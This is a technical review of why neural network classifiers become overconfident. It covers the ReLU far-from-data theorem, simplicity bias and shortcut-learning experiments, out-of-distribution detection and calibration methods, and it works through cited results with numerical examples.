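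Rescaling the scores can remove nearly all of this gap. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, analyse Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one number and adds another, both fitted on held-out data. They prove that it gives calibrated probabilities in this kind of problem if the held-out set is large and the true probabilities follow the cumulative normal curve, which closely resembles the logistic curve. In the example with 2,000 training examples, the added number is zero, so Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling. Li and Sur's formula gives a temperature of about 1.33, which turns a stated 90% into 84%.

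### Inputs far from the training data

The third result concerns ReLU networks given inputs far outside the range of the training data. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z unchanged. Among inputs that switch on the same units, every logit is therefore a linear function of the input plus a constant. These groups of inputs divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions.

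*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 1. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line can't leave one and return, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one. In that region the logit of class k is α × (v_k · x) + c_k, where v_k and c_k are fixed. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest v_k · x and each of the others therefore grows linearly with α, and that class's softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same v_k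 in that region, and "almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest v_k · x.

The two-feature network with weights (2, 2) is linear everywhere, so it has one region. Its confidence is 0.55 on the input (1, −0.9), where the features nearly cancel, 0.88 on an input ten times as large, and 0.998 on one thirty times as large. The exact tie (1, −1) stays at 0.5 however much we scale it. The network weighs both features equally, so the rising confidence doesn't come from neglecting one of them. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the rise, because with T = 2 an input only has to be twice as large to get the same confidence.

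The proof doesn't involve training, so it also applies to a network with random weights. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes the argument about regions, which concerns what the architecture can represent, from Xu and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin. Their proof relies on a theory of what gradient descent converges to.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other uncertainty measures, including some computed from groups of ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values as the input becomes more extreme, so they stop reflecting how far away the input is.

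Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training example x_l, all these terms approach zero. The logits then become equal, and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. The theorem also specifies how far is far enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training example, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once

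r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

A is the largest total difference between the coefficients α_kl of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. High confidence far from the data is therefore specific to certain architectures.

### Does this matter for real images?

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the origin. They measured how much they had to scale random noise before ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers clipped the pixel values back to the valid range,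 the networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the clipped inputs.

The clipped images are unusual, though, because scaling uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the pixel values above 1, and clipping then leaves an almost white image. The theorem doesn't explain the high confidence on these images, because clipping moves them off the straight line used in the proof. It also doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on the photographs of house numbers, whose pixel values are in the normal range. Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend on bounded inputs, where confidence fell as images became less familiar.

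Some later work removes the effect by construction. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are linear in the network's internal features G_i(x), but the extra class has the logit

Σ_i w_i G_i(x)² + b, with every w_i > 0

As the internal features grow, their squares eventually exceed any linear function of them. Suppose a network has one internal feature g, an ordinary class has a logit of g, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1g² − 5. At g = 10, the ordinary class has a probability of 0.993. At g = 20, the ordinary class has a logit of 20 and the extra class has a logit of 35, so the ordinary class's probability is less than one in a million. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, the extra class has the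 highest probability for almost any input that is scaled up far enough.

They compared this method with others by measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower share is better. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first column is for noise scaled by 10,000, and the second is an average over six image sets with normal pixel values, two of which consist of noise.

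| Method | Scaled noise | Normal pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the internal features | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20% | 6% |
| Extra class with a squared logit | 0% | 6% |

The Gaussian mixture fixes overconfidence on scaled noise but helps much less on normal images, where replacing the linear logit with a squared one makes no real difference. Both extra-class methods trained on 300,000 additional images as examples of unfamiliar inputs, which probably explains most of their advantage on normal images. The behaviour that Hein and colleagues proved is therefore probably not the main reason networks fail to recognise that images of normal magnitude are unfamiliar.

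The theorem also doesn't cover every modern architecture. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each input separately, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Confidence can still be very high, because a gap of 10 between two logits gives a probability of 0.99995.

### Ruling out these causes in experiments

Temperature scaling corrects only the size of the weights, so it can serve as a control for weight growth. With T = 10, the confidence of the network with weights (22, 18) falls back to 0.60 on conflicts. If a network remains highly confident on conflicts after temperature scaling on familiar held-out data, large weights alone can't be the reason.

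This control fails if the network makes no errors on the held-out data, which is common with artificial datasets. Lowering T then always lowers the loss, for the same reason that enlarging the weights does during training, so the fitted temperature approaches zero and confidence rises further. A better measure in that case is the logit gap on conflict inputs divided by the gap on ordinary inputs. This ratio is 1 for the weights (4, 0), 0.1 for (22, 18) and 0 for (2, 2), and changing T does not affect it.

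More training examples per parameter should shrink the gap that Bai and colleagues describe. If confidence on conflicts stays high as the training set grows, estimation error is probably not the cause. A fall in confidence is harder to interpret, because more data can also change which feature a network relies on, as it did in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

Test inputs should also have a normal magnitude, so that Hein and colleagues' mechanism doesn't affect confidence. Conflict images that combine parts of training images usually meet this condition. Checking for valid pixel values is not enough, since the nearly white noise images would pass. A stricter check would compare the test images with the training images on brightness, contrast and the size of the internal features they produce.

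## Experiments with datasets built to contain simple and complex features

Ordinary photographs contain an unknown number of cues that predict the label, so it is hard to tell which ones a network ignores. Several groups have therefore built datasets with cues they planted themselves. They can change one cue, leave the others alone and check whether the network's output changes. This directly tests the invariance step of the causal claim, but most of these experiments did not measure calibration.

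### Scrambling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues built several datasets from linear and slab features. In one, each example has 50 coordinates, any of which predicts the label perfectly. One coordinate is linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, and the other 49 are 5-slab features. Another dataset combines one 5-slab feature with 49 7-slab features, so even the simplest feature isn't linear. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no feature corresponds to a single input of the network.

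For a more realistic test, they joined small images in pairs, always putting a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The digit is meant to be the simple feature and the vehicle the complex one.

To test whether a trained network uses a feature, the researchers replace its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The feature still takes typical values but no longer carries information about the label. They then measure how well the network's score ranks positive examples above negative ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). In these balanced datasets, perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives about 0.5.

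| Dataset | AUC with the simple feature scrambled | AUC with all complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 5-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 49 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and vehicle | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks for the slab data, and four standard image networks for the pictures. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a single simple one, and it did not change with the optimiser, the activation function, the weight penalty or the scale of the initial weights. Networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was removed, reaching 100% accuracy on the slab data from the same number of examples. One of the image networks told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time under the same condition.

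An AUC of 1.0 doesn't by itself establish invariance, because scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. In the two-feature network with weights (2.2, 1.8), scrambling the second feature turns half the inputs into conflicts and lowers the confidence on them from 0.98 to 0.60, yet every positive example still outranks every negative one. Two other findings rule out this kind of reliance on the complex features. When Shah and colleagues scrambled all the complex features, the distribution of logits for positive examples stayed essentially the same. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, whereas the two-feature network would have kept an AUC of about 0.8 if its first feature had been scrambled.

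The starting weights affected which features the network used. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slab features alone, then replaced one of them with a linear feature and continued training. The network kept some of its reliance on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they moved the weights at least halfway back to random ones before the second stage, the network used only the linear feature after training. Pretrained networks that already represent complex features may therefore show a weaker simplicity bias than networks trained from scratch.

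### How confident were these networks?

Shah and colleagues report accuracy, AUC and logits, but not ECE or any other calibration measure. They infer overconfidence from the unchanged logits.

This inference is sound but limited. By their definition, scrambling takes all the complex features from one other example, which belongs to the opposite class about half the time, so about half the scrambled inputs are cue-conflict inputs, such as a zero paired with a truck. If the network were less confident on these, the logits of positive examples would have spread towards zero. They didn't, so the logit gap must be nearly as large on conflicts as on ordinary inputs. Large weights alone can't explain why confidence didn't fall, because they don't change the ratio between the two gaps. Scarce data and distance from the training data don't explain it either, because the networks had enough examples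 to learn the complex features and the scrambled inputs consist of ordinary parts of normal magnitude.

The rival explanations may still explain how high the confidence was. In most of these experiments, training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01. If this was the cross-entropy loss, the network typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.99 on the training examples. Stopping at a loss of 0.1 would have given about 0.90, presumably with the same invariance. Simplicity bias explains why the network is as confident on an input with conflicting features as on an ordinary one, and the length of training helps to explain why that confidence is 0.99.

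Whether 0.99 is too high depends on the dataset. When features conflict in the slab data, 49 perfectly predictive features indicate one class and a single one indicates the other, so near-certainty in favour of the single feature's class is hard to defend. Overconfidence is harder to establish for the image data. The image networks, which relied on the digit, were right on about 99.9% of the test images, while a classifier using only the vehicle could reach 95.4%. If we treat digit and vehicle as independent cues with these accuracies, a zero paired with a truck should still get a probability of about 0.98 for the zero's class, so the image networks may have ignored the vehicle without being very overconfident.

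### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

Preferring the simple feature doesn't reduce accuracy on familiar data if that feature is always right. To test a case where it is sometimes wrong, Shah and colleagues gave 10% of the examples a random linear coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label. The best linear rule then predicts 95% of the labels correctly, while each of the 49 other features, all 7-slabs, still predicts every label. They trained networks of six sizes, tried 180 combinations of training settings for each and kept the best. Test accuracy remained at 94–95%, and scrambling the linear coordinate lowered it to 50%.

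This dataset would have been good for measuring calibration, because we can calculate how confident a network should be if it uses only the linear coordinate. It should be certain outside the ambiguous band and have a confidence of 0.5 inside it. A network with these confidences would be perfectly calibrated, even though simplicity bias would reduce its accuracy.

The trained networks were probably not calibrated. They got 98–99.9% of the training labels right, including most of those in the band, so they must have memorised labels that the linear coordinate doesn't determine. They did no better than guessing on new examples in the band. A stronger weight penalty stopped the memorisation, and accuracy was then 95% on both training and test data. The networks evidently still hadn't learned the complex features, but without memorisation they should no longer have been certain inside the band.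 Simplicity bias therefore explains the errors in this dataset, but any overconfidence about them would come from memorisation.

Networks don't always rely on a simple cue throughout training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, but digit shape became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches weakened it. A digit's shape is probably much easier to learn than seven alternating slabs hidden by a random rotation, so networks may ignore the complex feature completely only when it is much harder to learn than the simple one.

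Shah and colleagues also tested two standard remedies. One was to use an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. For this test, the researchers raised the share of examples with an ambiguous linear coordinate to 50%, which limits a linear rule to 75% accuracy. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%, because their members relied on the same coordinate and misclassified the same examples. In data with only 5-slab features, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Engineers often treat disagreement among networks as a sign that a prediction is uncertain, but the networks in the first case almost never disagreed.

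The other remedy was adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors. The data had ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features, with wider gaps between the classes in the 7-slab features. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand alterations of size 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slab features could withstand 0.30. Networks trained against alterations of up to 0.25 withstood them by combining the 5-slab features, but still ignored the 7-slab features. At 0.30 and above, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

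The corresponding evidence from the digit-and-vehicle images is unclear. Shah and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks also ignored the vehicles. But they list accuracies of about 50% for images with scrambled vehicles, and networks that ignored the vehicles would score nearly 100%. They also list about 50% for normally trained networks, which had an AUC of 1.0 with scrambled vehicles in the main experiment. The column is probably mislabelled and may show the results for scrambled digits.

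### Features that are easy to extract

Slab experiments vary the complexity of a feature, but a feature can also be easy to use because it is large or appears many times in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease of extraction "availability". They distinguish it from "predictivity", the share of labels a feature predicts correctly on its own.

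In the researchers' main experiments, each example has a shortcut feature and a core feature. Both are normally distributed, with a positive average in one class and a negative average in the other. The researchers multiply each feature by its own factor and embed the two in an input with 100 coordinates. Increasing the shortcut's factor makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the class.

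These features sometimes disagree in the training data, so Bayes' rule determines the right probability for every input, a standard that the slab data lack. Hermann and colleagues measure how closely a network's answers follow the shortcut rather than the core feature, then subtract the same measure for the optimal classifier. The difference is the network's *shortcut bias*.

When both features predicted 90% of the labels, networks relied too much on the more available one. Amplifying that feature enough made them prefer it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear networks had little bias. Under simplifying assumptions, Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks don't favour the more available feature, while wide ReLU networks always favour it when the two are equally predictive.

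The same preference appeared in images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape encoded one feature. An 18-layer image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. Neither colour is more complex than the other, so the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary can't explain the preference.

Hermann and colleagues scored only the classes that the networks chose, not their confidence, but their setup lets us calculate how wrong the confidence could be. Suppose both features have a predictivity of 90% and, within each class, a correlation of 0.6, as in their experiments. The features then indicate different classes in about 12% of inputs. When one feature equals its average for class A and the other equals its average for class B, the optimal probability of each class is 0.5. A network that used only the shortcut and was perfectly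 calibrated on familiar data would instead give a probability of 0.96 to the class the shortcut indicates. It would also give 0.96 when both features equal their averages for the same class, although the optimal probability is then 0.98. These errors cancel across the inputs that share a shortcut value, so the network's ECE would be zero.

### Networks tested without the cue

In the digit experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, colour (red, green or blue) indicated the class in training, but the test zeros lacked this colour. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a missing cue rather than a misleading one. In another version, the researchers replaced the colour with a single coloured pixel in the top left corner, and the zeros lacked this pixel too.

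They also varied the share of training images that contained the cue, then measured accuracy on digits from the familiar classes with the cue removed. The table gives the results for groups of three networks after 25 epochs. Random guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

| Training images with the cue | Accuracy after training with colour | Accuracy after training with a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
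| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

The networks learned little about digit shapes when every training image was coloured, but when half the images lacked colour, they had to learn the shapes and did so almost as well as without the colour cue. The pixel results are less certain because their standard errors are 6 to 11 percentage points.

To describe the uncertainty about the zeros, Wimmer and colleagues split it into two parts using entropy, which is lowest when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability:

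entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Suppose three networks are each certain of a different class. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average gives each class a probability of one third, which has the highest possible entropy. All the uncertainty comes from disagreement. When every training image was coloured, the groups came close to this. Each network was badly overconfident, but the average prediction had almost the lowest possible confidence. Networks trained without a cue gave a weaker signal that the zeros were unfamiliar. A planted shortcut can therefore make single networks more overconfident while making disagreement better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

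The study's charts show only the least confident 20% of predictions, a selection that probably favours disagreement. But Wimmer and colleagues write that with fully coloured training data, the pattern held for almost all the zeros.

The members of their ensembles contradicted one another, whereas those of Shah and colleagues made the same mistakes, probably because the training data constrained the answer to different degrees. In the slab data, all networks learn nearly the same threshold on the linear coordinate, so they treat an ambiguous value alike. In the fully coloured training set, every image had the coloured pixel, so the response to an uncoloured image could depend on each network's random starting weights. Even then, the members began to agree again late in training.

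It is also uncertain whether a network treats an uncoloured digit as lacking a cue. In a colour image, white combines red, green and blue at full intensity, so a white stroke may have activated all three colour cues, depending on how the researchers encoded the zeros. All three logits would then be large, and small differences between networks could determine which class each one predicted.

### Unfamiliar images that contain the shortcut

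Another type of test input contains the shortcut but none of the features that define the classes. For a network that classifies birds usually seen against forest or water, one example is a photograph of a forest with no bird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) calls such an image a *spurious OOD input*. A *non-spurious OOD input*, such as a photograph of a kitchen, contains neither a bird nor a familiar background.

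The two-feature example predicts different results for the forest and the kitchen. For the input (1, 0), which has only the simple feature, the biased network with weights (4, 0) has a confidence of 0.98, and the network with weights (2, 2) has a confidence of 0.88. For (0, 0), which has neither feature, both networks have a confidence of 0.5. A stronger correlation between the shortcut and the label should encourage the network to rely on the shortcut, which should make the forest, but not the kitchen, harder to detect as unfamiliar.

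Strengthening the correlation in the training set severely worsened detection of both spurious and non-spurious inputs. The result for spurious inputs fits simplicity bias, but the result for non-spurious inputs needs a further explanation. One possibility is that the kitchen's colours partly resemble one of the two backgrounds. Another is feature overlap, since a network that has learned little beyond the background may represent many different scenes in nearly the same way. Detection results measure how well uncertainty ranks the inputs, so they don't show how far confidence exceeded the warranted level.

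There has been little follow-up. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes the effect of spurious correlations on detection as underexplored. It identifies fine-tuning of the pretrained network and the choice of detection score as important influences on whether detectors mistake spurious inputs for familiar ones.

### Chest X-rays, layer by layer

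A medical study comes closest to a controlled comparison of confidence. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained 18-layer networks to detect pneumothorax in 2,914 chest X-rays. One network learned from the original images, and the others from copies in which a planted cue matched the diagnosis perfectly. The cue was faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place.

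After training, they attached a simple linear classifier to several layers and measured the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5. The networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than the one trained on clean images. The difference was already extreme in the earliest layers with noise, but became large only in later layers with the squares. The depth at which confidence rises is therefore a rough measure of a cue's simplicity that doesn't require counting thresholds. A network can detect noise with very little processing, but it has to combine neighbouring pixels to detect a square.

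Boland and colleagues call the shortcut networks overconfident because they were more confident than the clean network, but that comparison alone doesn't show overconfidence. A network whose shortcut always predicts the class should be more confident than one that has to detect a collapsed lung. The extra confidence becomes unwarranted only when the shortcut stops predicting the class, as it did in the test set, where the shortcut was equally common in both classes.

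The study's accuracy results provide the missing evidence. Boland and colleagues compared the detection rate for diseased patients whose images followed the training pattern with the rate for those whose images broke it. The table shows the difference between the two rates.

| Images following the planted pattern in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
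| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| No planted cue | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A difference of 1.00 means the network detected every diseased patient whose image followed the pattern and none of the others. If the two groups were the same size, the network was right about only half of the diseased patients. With two classes, a network's confidence in its prediction is never below 0.5, so the network was overconfident on these patients if its average confidence was above 0.5.

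The lower rows also matter for the causal claim because reliance on the cue fell steadily as the correlation weakened. This suggests that these networks, like the one Kina and Petersen trained on images with chest drains, weighed the cue against the signs of disease instead of ignoring those signs.

### From planted cues to natural data

Experiments with planted cues provide good evidence of causation. If two training sets differ only in the cue, any difference in confidence between the networks trained on them must come from the cue or its effect on training. The experimenter also knows which inputs contain conflicting features, which is rarely the case with natural images.

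Researchers choose how simple, strong and reliable a planted cue is. One peer reviewer of Shah and colleagues objected that researchers can always construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased method fails, so the paper needed separate evidence that its datasets were realistic. The same reviewer noted that overconfidence could have other explanations, and asked why handwritten digits should count as simpler than photographs. Another reviewer thought the paper overused the word "explains" for a study of toy data, and lowered the score by a point after the authors replied. The published version presents its broader conclusions as conjecture but still states that simplicity bias "explains" several known weaknesses of neural networks.

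Hermann and colleagues used photographs of birds against different backgrounds, and photographs of faces in which smiling was correlated with a label for attractiveness. The photographs were natural, but the researchers set the correlations by choosing which ones to include. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong class fell sharply, and much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, improved accuracy on these images. Networks therefore give too much weight to some natural cues as well.

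The effect on a network's overall calibration depends on how far its confidence exceeds its accuracy on conflicts and on how common conflicts are. If a network is 98% confident and always wrong on conflicts, they add about 2 percentage points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy when they make up 2% of the data, and about 20 points when they make up 20%. Experiments with planted cues can measure the gap on conflicts, but the share of conflicts has to be measured in data from the network's actual use.

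## Measurements of confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence usually falls as inputs become less familiar, so any explanation of overconfidence has to predict which unfamiliar inputs still receive high confidence and which do not.

### A drift towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured how predictions change as inputs move away from the training data. They compared each prediction with the best constant guess, the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes each get 0.1.

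The researchers used eight training datasets, including everyday photographs, skin-lesion images, faces and product reviews. They trained some networks with cross-entropy, some with squared error, and others to predict a number together with a standard deviation. They scored how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't separate the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. For all three losses, predictions moved closer to the best constant guess as the score rose.

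Another possibility is that every output shrinks towards zero on unfamiliar inputs. This would also flatten a softmax, so results from classifiers can't rule it out. But the networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger ones on unfamiliar inputs, and the best constant guess also has a larger standard deviation.

These results don't show whether confidence fell far enough. Most of the test images still showed familiar classes, for example as sketches or with added noise, so confidence should have matched the network's accuracy on them, which also tends to fall. If noise lowers a network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 and its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40, its predictions have moved towards the constant guess, but its overconfidence has grown from 1 percentage point to 30. For product reviews, Kang and colleagues tried to make the test set less familiar by keeping only reviews that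 had been misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes even with familiar data, so this selection could have produced part of the trend.

The drift can still be useful for decisions. In one experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the probability of being right was above 0.8. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is a reward of −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and they earned much more than ordinary classifiers, which never abstained. Their rewards were closer to those of a classifier recalibrated on the unfamiliar test data.

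### How the signal fades

Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called bias terms. Kang and colleagues propose that confidence falls in four steps:

1. The internal representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond.
2. Multiplying it by those weights therefore gives a smaller result than for a familiar input.
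3. The loss accumulates over the layers, until the bias terms determine most of the output.
4. The bias terms alone produce roughly the best constant guess.

They found this pattern in networks tested on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. To check the last step, they calculated the output a network would give if the representation in a late layer were zero, and found that it was close to the best constant guess. Representations also shrank in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

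Confidence can fall slowly even when the signal shrinks a lot. Suppose three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data, and a network's bias terms reproduce these shares. If an input adds 6 to the logit of the most common class, the network's confidence in that class is 0.998. Halving the signal to 3 lowers confidence only to 0.953, and halving the signal again lowers confidence to 0.82. Confidence falls to 0.5, the best constant guess for that class, only when the signal is zero.

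Kang and colleagues also analysed deep ReLU networks without bias terms. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, gradient descent with very small steps favours weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction, so any representation outside that direction produces a small output. They hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs produce such representations, which their measurements support but their theorem doesn't prove. They also show that if a bias term is added to the last layer, its value depends on the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin, so it matches the overall class shares only if those examples are representative.

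Dependence on a few directions is close to what Morwani and colleagues call simplicity bias. But here it lowers confidence on any input that lacks the relevant features, as in the two-feature network with weights (4, 0). Simplicity bias therefore predicts high confidence only on unfamiliar inputs that contain the simple feature, or something that the network responds to in the same way.

### Where confidence rises instead

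Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift. In one, they altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The network's predictions moved further from the constant guess, and the representations grew in every layer they measured. Because the method uses the network's gradients to choose the changes, it may align the representations with the weights.

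The other exception was networks that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant guess, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it and enlarged the representations. The networks also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they did not test this. If they are right, the networks had learned a shortcut and responded to the noise as they would to very wrinkled skin.

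The drift is compatible with Hein and colleagues' proof that confidence approaches 1 when an input is scaled up. Hein and colleagues increase the input's length without changing its direction, while Kang and colleagues, in their theory, limit the length and study unfamiliar directions. If an unfamiliar image produces a tenth of the signal of an equally bright familiar one in a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling the unfamiliar image up tenfold makes its signal as large. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar.

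### Dividing up the failures of detection

Softmax confidence detected OOD inputs with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues tried to explain why it worked this well when many researchers held that it can't reflect unfamiliarity. Part of their explanation is that a network filters out everything except the features that distinguish its classes, so an unfamiliar input produces weak activations or unusual combinations of them.

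The final representation z of an input has a length and a direction. Pearce and colleagues derive a simple formula for confidence by assuming that the weight vectors of the K classes are evenly spread and that z is equally far in angle from every class but the nearest:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−‖z‖ × (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the representation and θ is its angle to the weight vector of the predicted class. With ten classes, the formula gives these values:

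| Length of z | cos θ = 1 (familiar direction) | cos θ = 0.5 (less familiar direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.702 |

Neither change alone lowers confidence much in this example, but the two together do.

The arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors also affects how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three classes of digits, with the last layer's weights either fixed in various arrangements or free to adjust, then tested them on pictures of clothing. All the networks classified digits with about 99.5% accuracy, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to adjust. A poorly arranged last layer can therefore cause detection failures even if the network doesn't neglect complex features.

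To find out why detection falls short of 100%, they trained 18-layer networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They divided the missing AUROC among three causes by changing the uncertainty score:

- *Saturation* occurs when probabilities are so close to 1 that rounding makes them identical and the score can't rank them. Dividing the logits by 10 restores the ranking, so any improvement measures the loss from saturation.
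- *Extrapolation* occurs when the softmax is confident in a region of the representation space that contains little training data. The researchers replaced the softmax with an estimate of how densely training inputs fill each region, and counted the further improvement as the loss from extrapolation.
- *Feature overlap* accounts for whatever AUROC was still missing.

| Training data | Saturation | Extrapolation | Feature overlap |
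|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Losses are in percentage points of AUROC. The published table's 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10 is a misprint for 10.7. The density score reached 89.3%, which is 10.7 points below 100%, and the published mean of 7.4 is correct only with the corrected value. The table's caption also gives saturation as the dominant cause, although the table shows no loss from saturation in these networks.

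In networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, the mean losses were only 0.3 points for saturation, 0.2 for extrapolation and 0.0 for overlap. Pre-training probably helped, but the comparison was not controlled, because the pre-trained networks also had a different architecture and learned from different datasets, including satellite images, pets, flowers and bean plants. These datasets are easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain small photographs of animals and vehicles.

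None of these losses measures overconfidence, since AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs. A network can lose AUROC by being properly uncertain, because a familiar but ambiguous image given a confidence of 0.5 will rank alongside unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues count such losses as extrapolation. This may help explain the 9.7 points for clothing, where some classes look much alike.

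The overlap figures have a similar problem. A network trained on house numbers can correctly recognise a handwritten 7, but this test counts high confidence on that image as a failure. Pearce and colleagues warn that their results do not measure calibration.

### Unusually strong activations

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about internal representations. They recorded the activations just before the last layer of a 50-layer ImageNet network. On familiar images, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit. On unfamiliar images, it varied widely between units, and a few had very high averages.

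The ReAct method caps every activation at a limit, set so that 90% of activations on familiar images fall below it. This improved the detection of unfamiliar images, while accuracy on familiar ones fell only from 75.1% to 73.8%. With softmax confidence as the score, mean AUROC over four datasets of unfamiliar images rose from 82.0% to 87.1%. With the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, it rose from 86.2% to 93.0%.

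An AUROC of 82% before clipping means softmax confidence was already usually lower on unfamiliar images. The strong activations made this difference smaller without reversing it. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, clipping reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 58% to 31% with the energy score, but only from 67% to 58% with softmax confidence. This may be because the energy score changes when all logits rise by the same amount, while the softmax does not. If the strong activations mostly raised the overall level of the logits, they would have had less effect on confidence than on the energy score.

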